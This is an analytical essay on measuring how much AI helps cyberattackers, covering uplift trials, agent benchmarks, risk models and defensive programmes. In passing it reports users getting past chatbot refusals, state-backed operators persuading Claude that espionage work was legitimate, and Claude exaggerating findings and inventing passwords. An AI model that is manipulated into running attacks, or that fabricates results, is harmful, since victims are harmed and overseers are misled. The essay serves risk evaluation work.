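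A more basic difficulty is that the teams chose for themselves whether to use AI. A team that enters a contest with a working AI agent has probably prepared more and knows more about software than the average entrant, which can greatly distort a comparison. In a contest of 1,000 teams, for example, 100 strong teams might solve 20 challenges each and 900 weak ones 5 each, with AI making no difference to anyone. If half the strong teams and a tenth of the weak ones used AI, the teams with AI would average 10.4 challenges and the rest 5.9, so AI would appear to raise performance by almost 80%.

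A later contest provides direct evidence of this kind of sorting. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that in its 2026 competition for company security teams, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75. The company acknowledges that this does not prove the agents caused the better results. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* says that the teams that registered agents were the ones that least needed help. The agents' accounts submitted 4.2% of all flags, although people may well have also used AI through their own accounts.

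Selection could also have worked against AI in the 2025 contest, for example if the best hackers preferred to compete unaided and the AI teams were mostly programmers curious about agents. The data don't show whether selection favoured AI or worked against it. A ratio of 3.2 is large enough that some real benefit seems likely, but the contest results don't show how large the benefit is or who gets most of it. RAND's small randomised groups are more informative on both questions than a thousand teams that chose whether to use AI, provided the control group didn't use it.

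Student competitions raise the related question of whether people who get better results with AI have become better hackers. CyLab Security Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026) finds that newcomers now arrive better prepared than in any of the previous six years, while students who return to compete improve at nearly half the earlier rate. The academy, which is part of Carnegie Mellon University, takes this as a sign that people can now get right answers without building the skill. That may be so, but newcomers who start at a higher level also have less room to improve, and the kind of student who returns may have changed. The distinction matters less for risk assessment than for teaching, because an attacker who understands nothing can still do damage as long as the model keeps answering.

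### Refusals, short sessions and passive targets

In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages to get past them. This seriously delayed roughly 16 people in a group of about 78. Hong and colleagues had switched off the safety filters in their laboratory trial, so they estimated how much the models' knowledge helped a novice, while RAND estimated how much the models helped with their safeguards in place.

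RAND's figures probably understate what a determined attacker could get from a model without safeguards, and may understate it most for beginners. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, 91% of the refusals and other guardrail errors occurred in the chats of people with little AI experience. One contestant asked outright for a target's social security number. A third group with access to unfiltered models would have shown how much the safeguards reduced the uplift.

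Session length is harder to interpret. Eight hours is much shorter than the 39 four-hour sessions in the biology trial, and real attackers can take weeks. More time would help people with AI recover from bad advice, but it would also let the control group learn from the internet, so longer sessions could either widen the gap or close it. RAND's finding about early steps makes this question important, because a head start that helps over one day may help much less over a month.

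The practice machines also had no defenders watching for intruders or locking them out, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders. Passive targets make success easier for everyone, but their effect on the difference between the groups depends on whether AI makes novices harder or easier to detect. Reports of real attacks can't settle this because they lack a control group. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who breached 14 companies, but nobody knows how many he would have breached without AI.

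Random assignment and separate skill tiers were easy to adapt from biology studies, and they are the main reason to trust the RAND trial more than the contests. But the trial's results apply only to people typing questions into 2025 chatbots. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to an AI agent released a few months later, it solved every one in under an hour.

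## What does uplift measure when an AI agent runs the attack?

The agent that solved RAND's hacking challenges was Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model run commands on a computer and work through a long task by itself. Sperisen and colleagues ran it with two models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and paid less than $20 for all the challenges. Their prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a process hung. In the earlier human trial, almost everyone failed the harder challenges, even with a chatbot and eight hours.

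In the follow-up, the researchers typed the prompts themselves rather than having novices do it, so we don't know how many beginners would have managed to install Claude Code or would have given up. The models were also newer than the chatbots in the human trial, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of letting them act. In addition, one model started from progress that a different model had already made on a target, which reduced the time and money it needed. These reservations are still small compared with the change from near-universal failure to complete success.

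Suppose that an agent always succeeds at some attack. A novice who succeeds 5% of the time without it gains 95 percentage points, and an expert who succeeds 40% of the time gains 60, although both now get exactly the same result. With the agent, the chance of success $p_1$ is 1 for everyone, so

$$\text{uplift} = p_1 - p_0 = 1 - p_0$$

and any difference between two people's uplift is just a difference in where they started. A trial would find dramatic skill-levelling here, but only because the agent ignores the skill of the person using it.

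What does still vary is whether people can get the agent to work for them at all. They may fail to install it, run out of money, lose their accounts or meet refusals. If $a$ is the chance that a person gets the agent working on the task, and people who don't are back at their baseline, then

$$\text{uplift} = a \cdot 1 + (1-a)\,p_0 - p_0 = a(1 - p_0)$$

If 60% of novices and 95% of experts get that far, the novices gain 0.60 × 0.95 = 57 points and the experts gain 0.95 × 0.60 = 57 points. The uplift is the same, but a developer could reduce the risk from novices much further by making access harder, while the experts were already dangerous. So it is more useful to know who can get access, what each attack costs and how much human oversight it needs. Sperisen and colleagues expect access to keep getting easier, partly because chatbots can help people install the agents.

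### Capability, throughput and autonomy

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish two kinds of uplift in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Capability uplift is when AI improves people's skills so that more of them can launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift is when AI increases the scale and speed of attacks. They separately list novel risks from autonomous systems, including agents that scout targets or deceive people automatically, which could make attacks more effective and harder to notice.

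Capability uplift is roughly what the human trials measured. Throughput uplift can be large even when those trials would show no effect. If a hacker succeeds in one attempt out of 20 and has time for 10 attempts a month, she can expect one success every two months. An agent with the same success rate that makes 200 attempts a month would bring her ten successes a month. Her chance of success per attempt hasn't changed, so a trial that gave each participant one target would show zero uplift. Throughput uplift is close to volume uplift, which is an increase in how many attacks someone can make, rather than in how often they succeed.

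The third category overlaps with the other two. An autonomous agent that attacks a system for a beginner provides capability uplift, and running a hundred copies of it adds throughput uplift. The categories therefore work better as a list of effects to look for than as a way to sort incidents.

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, be expensive or require great skill. They propose tracking this cost the way economists track inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks. To choose the basket, they drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Evaluators would then estimate how much a model reduces the time and expertise each stage needs, how reliably it completes the stage, and whether it can repeat it across many targets.

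Suppose an attack takes a skilled person 100 days, split into three stages of 10, 60 and 30 days. A model that does the first stage instantly saves only 10% of the total, however well it scores on that kind of task. Cutting the second stage to 5 days would bring the total down to 45 and make the third stage the bottleneck. Defenders therefore can't learn much from a high benchmark score unless they have some idea which stage was holding attackers back.

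The DeepMind team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges, and it solved 11. They concluded that AI mostly gave attackers speed and scale rather than new abilities. That conclusion is long out of date, but the idea of measuring cost has lasted much better.

### Measuring the agent by itself

Most cyber evaluations now test what an AI agent can do without a human. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks time horizons, which express the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete as the time a human expert would need for them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) sets a model's time horizon at the task length where it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

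In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, a separate study by Lyptus Research put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024. At the 50% success rate used in that study, Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's follow-up, could complete tasks that take an expert about three hours.

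These studies use experts to measure how long tasks take, not as a control group. A time horizon of eight hours therefore doesn't show how much time anyone saved by using the model. An expert with the model might save roughly eight hours, while a novice gets work they could not have produced alone in any amount of time.

AISI is also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Just over a third of the task times come from timing experts, and the rest are estimates. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon for them.

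Longer exercises provide a partial check. AISI has two simulated company networks on which a model starts with a foothold and must carry out a whole sequence of attack steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts and the attack on the other in 3 of 10. No model had completed the second attack before. But nobody was defending either network, so these results are much better evidence of a model's persistence and planning than of its chances against a company with an alert security team.

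The token cap matters because an agent's chance of success depends heavily on how long it can keep trying. For its paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, to raise the usual limits, and AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra budget than older ones.

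AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Either figure could be the $p_1$ in an uplift calculation, depending on how much the attacker is willing to spend, so $p_1$ means little unless the budget is stated.

Even the 5% is ambiguous. The 50 million tokens for one long attempt would also pay for 25 short ones. If the model has an independent 5% chance each time, at least one of the 25 will succeed with probability

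$$1 - 0.95^{25} \approx 72\%$$

which is far better than the single long attempt. But if 5% means that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, the extra attempts achieve nothing. Evaluators therefore need repeated runs on the same task as well as an average over many tasks.

Irregular uses cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and all cost less than $60. At $10 a run, a 20% success rate means $50 per success, and a 40% rate means $25. In an uplift study, this improvement would count as 20 percentage points, but an attacker who can keep trying would pay half as much per success. Cost per success is high when the budget is too small to finish anything, falls as the budget grows, and eventually rises again as more money is spent on runs that have already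 gone wrong.

Cost per success is probably a good measure for mass attacks on poorly defended systems, but it is a poor one for an attack on a single well-defended system, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders and make the next one less likely to succeed. It also has to be compared with what the attacker would have spent without the agent. A success for $50 is a large change if the attacker would otherwise have had to hire a specialist for a week, and almost no change if a free tool does the same job.

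### What people still did in an AI-run campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, a handful of which succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and people did the rest. It based this estimate partly on the speed of the requests, which no human could have matched.

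The human operators chose the targets and persuaded Claude that the work was legitimate. They also decided when to move from scouting a target to breaking in, and which stolen data to keep. In one example from Anthropic, the AI worked for one to four hours on a stage that a person reviewed and approved in two to ten minutes.

The share of the work an AI does is a poor guide to uplift, though. These attackers were well-resourced professionals who might have broken into the same organisations by hand, only more slowly, in which case the AI mostly gave them throughput. If they would have failed without it, it gave them capability too. Nobody knows how a similar team would have done against the same 30 targets without Claude. Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups could now potentially run attacks on this scale, but this campaign is weak evidence for that because it was run by experts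 who built their own software around the model. RAND's follow-up is more directly relevant, even though its target machines were passive.

People also had to check Claude's claims, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* judges that this checking slowed the campaign and was one of the practical barriers to a completely hands-off attack. It also distinguishes the campaign from ordinary AI-assisted hacking, in which a person runs the operation and asks a model for help with parts of it.

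In late 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* offered an "autonomy gap" as a broader explanation for why fully automated attacks weren't already common. Within a few months, models had gone from almost never solving the company's hard, self-contained challenges to solving about 60% of them. But in large, messy environments they lost track of the plan, forgot what they had learned about the network and failed to recover from dead ends. Irregular warned against relying on these weaknesses to last, and the warning proved sound when Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network attack about six months later.

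### Exploiting flaws and finding them

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it cited a leap in the model's ability to find flaws in software and to exploit them. Finding a flaw means noticing a weakness in a program, and exploiting it is the separate ability to turn that weakness into a working attack. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares the evidence on each.

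The evidence of a leap in models' ability to build exploits is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this ability, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Sceptics who thought the two models were about equal were relying on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

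It is harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software, and serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations then rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models. The May figure is 3.6 times the 2025 level, and 3.6 times as much searching could explain all of the increase without any improvement in the model, as long as each dollar of searching found as many flaws as before.

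Epoch AI also points to curl, a widely used program whose maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. That is plausible, but curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world and may have had few flaws left for any model to find. If so, this test can't show whether Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than earlier models.

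Being able to build exploits also helps a model find flaws, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises few false alarms. In the espionage campaign, people had to stay involved partly because the AI's findings were unreliable. As models get better at confirming their own findings, attackers will have less reason to check them, and the human share of the work should shrink further. Defenders benefit too, since they also have to sort real flaws from imaginary ones.

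### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability explicitly requires a model to work with little or no human help. According to OpenAI's August 2026 statement on Astra, a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working exploits for them, "without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

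Neither condition compares a person who has the model with one who doesn't. They ask whether the model can do the whole job.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that follows from this definition. Astra, running up to 64 sub-agents at once, had to break into widely used, well-protected software. Security experts who use an AI agent to look for flaws usually steer it by suggesting where to search and stopping it from wasting time. In this test, OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or influence the research direction.

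Astra took 29 hours to compromise a browser, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

This is nearly a human uplift study in reverse, since it took the person's ideas away and checked whether the model still succeeded. A full version would measure

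$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent with expert}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent alone})$$

which is how much the expert contributes. OpenAI ran only the second arm. The first would be worth having, because if experts add a lot, then skilled attackers with Astra are considerably more dangerous than its solo results suggest. If they add little, or get in the way as the novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology study often did, the solo results are close to the whole story.

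OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) kept the Critical rating when the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

Outside testing supports most of this conclusion. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much. However, Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. On tasks that involved avoiding detection, it was hardly better than Sol, at 52% against 51%.

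OpenAI's experts and Irregular tested different targets, and may well have let the model run for different lengths of time, so their results don't strictly conflict. Together they are good evidence that Astra can break into some well-protected systems without help. It is much less certain that it can break into "many" of them, as the first condition requires. Treating the model as Critical was still the sensible decision, because wrongly assuming that it falls short would do far more harm than adding some unnecessary safeguards.

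Access determines how much of this capability a person gets. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defensive work later. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other safeguards add to these refusals. For most would-be attackers, $a$ is therefore small even though the agent's own success rate is high.

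Restricting access to the leading models seems to delay the spread of their cyber abilities by months rather than years, because models that anyone can download and run without a company's restrictions are not far behind. In July 2026 AISI reported that the best of these downloadable models trailed the leading ones in cyber ability by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. The Decoder put the new gap at about four months on narrow tasks and seven months on simulated network attacks.

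### The person who chooses the target

Some people would reply that the concept of uplift still applies when an agent runs the attack. People, not Claude Code, decided to attack RAND's machines, and the spies picked their own victims. Someone who can now have a company's network broken into, and couldn't before, has gained an ability, whether or not they understand how the attack works. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), takes roughly this view. It recommends asking how much closer a model brings a particular actor to causing a particular harm, given the money, skills and access the actor already has.

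This reply is right about the quantity to measure. If the outcome is what a person can bring about, rather than how well they perform a task, then the novice's 95-point gain in the earlier example is real, and it is what the marginal-risk formula needs. It isn't a problem that the gain depends on the person's starting point, because the new risk comes from people who couldn't attack before.

But the reply doesn't justify using human uplift studies as the main way to measure this quantity. For an attack that an agent completes reliably alone, evaluators can measure $p_1$ by running the agent and take $p_0$ from the control group of an earlier trial, provided the task hasn't changed. Recruiting another 157 people would mostly show how many of them can install software and get past refusals. That is useful to know, but evaluators could learn it from a much smaller and cheaper study.

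Human trials are still useful where the agent fails by itself. On a target that no model can break into unaided, such as the fully hardened systems in Irregular's tests, a skilled person working with an agent might succeed where a novice with the same agent would not. Uplift would then depend on the combination of person and model, as it did with the chatbots. Those targets are likely to include some of the most important ones, so human trials should continue even though agents have mastered the easier challenges, but with harder targets and more experts.

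The reply also weakens as the person's instructions get vaguer. Someone who asks an agent to break into a named company has clearly chosen the target. But if they only tell the agent to make money and let it choose the victims and methods, it is hard to say which attacks would count as success when comparing that person with and without the model. The CSIS article also allows for a case where the question is what a model enables itself to do. If no human intended the attack, there is no person whose baseline could be measured.

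## How do more attacks, new targets and stronger defences count?

Everyone in RAND's hacking trial had an assigned target, whereas criminals choose their own, largely by what an attack costs and what it is likely to earn. AI can change those costs and earnings, and therefore who attacks, whom they attack and how often, even if the chance of success against any particular target stays the same.

Suppose that breaking into a small firm takes $2,000 worth of labour and has a 2% chance of earning $50,000. The expected income is $1,000, which is less than the cost, so a criminal seeking profit would leave small firms alone. If an AI tool cuts the cost to $200, the same attack makes an average profit of $800. A trial with assigned targets would find no uplift, because the chance of success is still 2%, even though small firms are now worth attacking. In general, an attack is profitable on average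 when $pV > c$, where $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ is what a success earns and $c$ is the cost of trying. Trials like RAND's mostly measure $p$.

### Attackers' economics

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a model's score on hacking tasks is of little use for judging risk without an analysis of who would use the model and why. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, needs little skill or helps them get past defences. The harm then depends on which attackers adopt it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many more people it enables to carry out attacks.

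Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Researchers had worked hard to show that language models write convincing phishing emails. But the FBI's complaints centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. An industry group's count of attacks rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. If losing free domains reduced attacks that much, the difficulty of writing emails was probably not the main limit on phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite an argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case better writing might not help. They concede that slow adoption of language models could also explain the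 figures.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also put 100 technical questions that an attacker might plausibly ask to three leading models of 2024. The models answered at least 90% of the questions, and were right between a third and just over half of the time. The two researchers still judged the risk to be only moderate, because this kind of help didn't cut costs much and wouldn't get a complete novice through a whole attack.

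The argument still holds, but the judgment about risk is out of date. RAND's follow-up with an AI agent has since shown that both the cost and the skill barrier have fallen a long way, at least for undefended machines. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had warned that such automation would raise the risk considerably.

They also asked evaluators to include economic metrics, and some now do, such as Irregular, which measures cost per success. A few safety frameworks had already tried similar metrics. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI developer Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks, while OpenAI dropped, for unknown reasons, its early test of doubled productivity. There is still little evidence about which criminals adopt AI and what they use it for.

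### SaferAI's risk model

The most detailed attempt to include attackers' behaviour comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one they estimated

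$$\text{annual harm} = A \times f \times p \times D$$

where $A$ is the number of attackers, $f$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ is the damage per success. This is the risk formula used for biological weapons, $N p H$, with the number of attempts split into two parts.

To estimate $p$, they divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It has 14 broad tactics, such as gaining initial access to a network, moving between machines and extracting data. They assumed that an attack fails if any necessary step fails, so $p$ is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the previous step succeeded.

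They then estimated each quantity for a pre-AI baseline, in which attackers have no modern AI or get negligible help from it. The figures came from case studies, police and government data, and security companies' reports, mostly from the previous two or three years. A cybersecurity expert reviewed the baseline for each scenario.

Murray and colleagues then used two benchmarks to link AI ability to the four factors. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws that had earned their finders a reward. The researchers asked experts roughly how likely a ransomware group is to get past a given step if an AI can solve a particular task and all the easier ones. The experts gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers and gave a second set.

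Collecting estimates from experts is slow. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 experts whom SaferAI approached took part. They covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five security experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

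Finally, they combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible annual losses.

### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance at baseline. Trials with assigned tasks come closest to measuring this kind. Volume uplift is the total number of attempts, $A \times f$, with AI divided by the total at baseline. Target uplift is how much AI lets attackers move on to larger, more valuable or better-defended victims, and it has no simple formula.

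A made-up example shows how the first two combine:

| | Baseline | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | 1 |
| Successful attacks per year | 20 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Annual harm | $1 million | $4.5 million | 4.5 |

Efficacy uplift is 1.5 and volume uplift is 3, so harm rises by a factor of 4.5. A trial would detect at most the rise in the success rate from 2% to 3%, and would need thousands of participants to do so reliably. If the attackers also switched to larger firms, where each success does $100,000 of damage, the total would reach $9 million at the same 3% success rate. That rate would probably fall, however, because larger firms tend to be better defended.

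The factors are also less independent than the multiplication suggests. Suppose the 100 established attackers reach a 3% success rate, but the 50 newcomers manage only 1%. Together they would succeed in 70 of 3,000 attempts, or 2.3%. Efficacy uplift across all attackers would be only 1.17, even though the established attackers' success rate had risen by half, because AI had also brought in weaker attackers.

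Safety frameworks don't yet deal with this well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, notes that most companies' cyber thresholds focus on help for low-skilled attackers. The Forum leaves open how to weigh the combined uplift to many novices against uplift that helps one actor carry out a very large attack.

### What SaferAI found

With the AI of late 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could complete every task in the two benchmarks. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

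No single factor was the main cause of the increase across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues measured each factor's contribution by the logarithm of its ratio, so that the contributions add up instead of multiplying. By this measure, the extra attempts per attacker account for 46% of the rise in the example above, while the extra attackers and the higher success rate account for 27% each. In SaferAI's own scenarios, attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor. The simulated experts' stated reasons were that criminals who attack more often are more likely to attract the police, and that criminals lack the infrastructure to expand.

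Murray and colleagues looked for target uplift by comparing the same kind of attack on small and large victims, and the evidence was mixed. The number of ransomware attackers rose for small companies but hardly at all for large ones. For infrastructure sabotage, the number of attackers grew more for large facilities, but the number of successful attacks grew more for small ones. Attacks that nobody currently attempts are even harder to handle, because the baseline number of attackers is zero and there is nothing to scale up.

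These results deserve caution, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in harm, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups largely agreed about probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the estimates are multiplied together, so halving the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack cuts the total harm to an eighth.

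The two scenarios where AI seemed to reduce harm, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, are probably in part a statistical artefact. For quantities, SaferAI used a distribution whose average is

$$\frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{best guess} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 100 but could be anywhere from 50 to 650, which gives an average of 183. A simulated expert thinks AI will increase the number slightly, and gives a best guess of 110 with a range of 80 to 140. The average is now 110, so the best guess has risen by 10% but the average has fallen by 40%. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow and symmetric in this way. The simulated experts also argued that the AI of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That may be true, but we can't tell from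 the model how much of the fall is real.

The largest increase was for phishing, which fits poorly with Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument. The simulated experts pointed out that AI can write personalised emails and research the recipients, but neither skill helps much if something else limits phishing attacks. The two benchmarks also don't test social engineering. The phishing estimate may be the weakest of the nine, even though AI-assisted phishing is a very plausible threat.

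The inputs are also becoming outdated. SaferAI's "current" level assumed that models could do 55% of Cybench tasks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading score was about 93% by July 2026, so Cybench can no longer distinguish between the best models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written partly by SaferAI staff, points out that frameworks such as ATT&CK describe human attackers whose methods are relatively stable. An agent that runs attacks by itself could change both the number of steps in an attack and the chance of completing each one.

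The approach is still useful, mainly because it shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks that police pressure won't hold back attackers with AI agents can change $f$ and see how the result changes. I would trust the approach more if it calculated the number of attackers from their costs and profits, which it currently includes only through the experts' judgment.

The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), emphasises the likelihood of each step over its cost because likelihood may apply to more kinds of risk. That choice is reasonable for a general method, but it leaves out much of what decides whether profit-driven criminals attack.

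### Checking the estimates against real losses

Cybercrime figures are too poor to test a model that predicts more cybercrime well. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, put the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% increase would add $100 billion, enough to reach the damage thresholds that some AI companies use. Nobody could see such an increase directly in the data, because many victims don't report crimes and definitions keep changing.

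Anterola and colleagues used that $500 billion as the baseline for a similar calculation about a model as capable as Mythos Preview. On their central assumptions, to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what an ordinary public service allows. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year, or 13% of the baseline. They chose most of the inputs for illustration, so the figure is very uncertain. An increase of that size would also be hard to confirm or rule out afterwards.

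Average damage per success also gives little information about rare disasters. A July 2026 study of the US power grid in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series estimates that, to be catastrophic, an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week. That is some 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused, so past losses provide almost no evidence of how likely such an attack is.

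### When defenders have AI too

SaferAI didn't model how defenders would respond, partly because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster. Its results therefore cover only uplift to attackers. Net risk could be higher or lower than the baseline once both sides use AI.

In the earlier example, suppose that defenders' use of AI cuts the chance of success from 3% to 1%, half the rate before anyone had AI. The 3,000 attempts now produce 30 successes and $1.5 million of harm, which is still 50% above the original $1 million. Because the number of attempts tripled, defenders would have to get the success rate below 0.67% to leave the victims better off overall.

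Project Glasswing is the best-known attempt to give defenders a head start. Through it, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

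Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them. By late May, maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. That was early, since maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw is published. But Anthropic (2026) states on its public dashboard that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects and still knew of patches for only 629 of those flaws, about one in eight.

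The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a far worse count, with 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, or 0.6%. But Anthropic had not yet reported most of those findings to maintainers, so they had little chance to fix them. The 217 also come from a public ledger that reveals details only gradually, which probably explains much of the gap with Anthropic's 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, so neither count measures the programme's full benefit.

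VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger looks exaggerated. But the figure would be the same if the programme were working and defenders were fixing flaws before attackers could use them. More worryingly, VulnCheck reports that findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. It takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while reports wait, in which case attackers can presumably find them too.

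Much of the delay comes from a shortage of people. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and patching of flaws in the JavaScript ecosystem, on which much of the web runs. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused its security operations for almost three weeks from 17 September to give the volunteers a rest. It still published a record 34 flaws that month. Companies that own their code can patch flaws faster. Anthropic reports that business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool based on one of its publicly available models.

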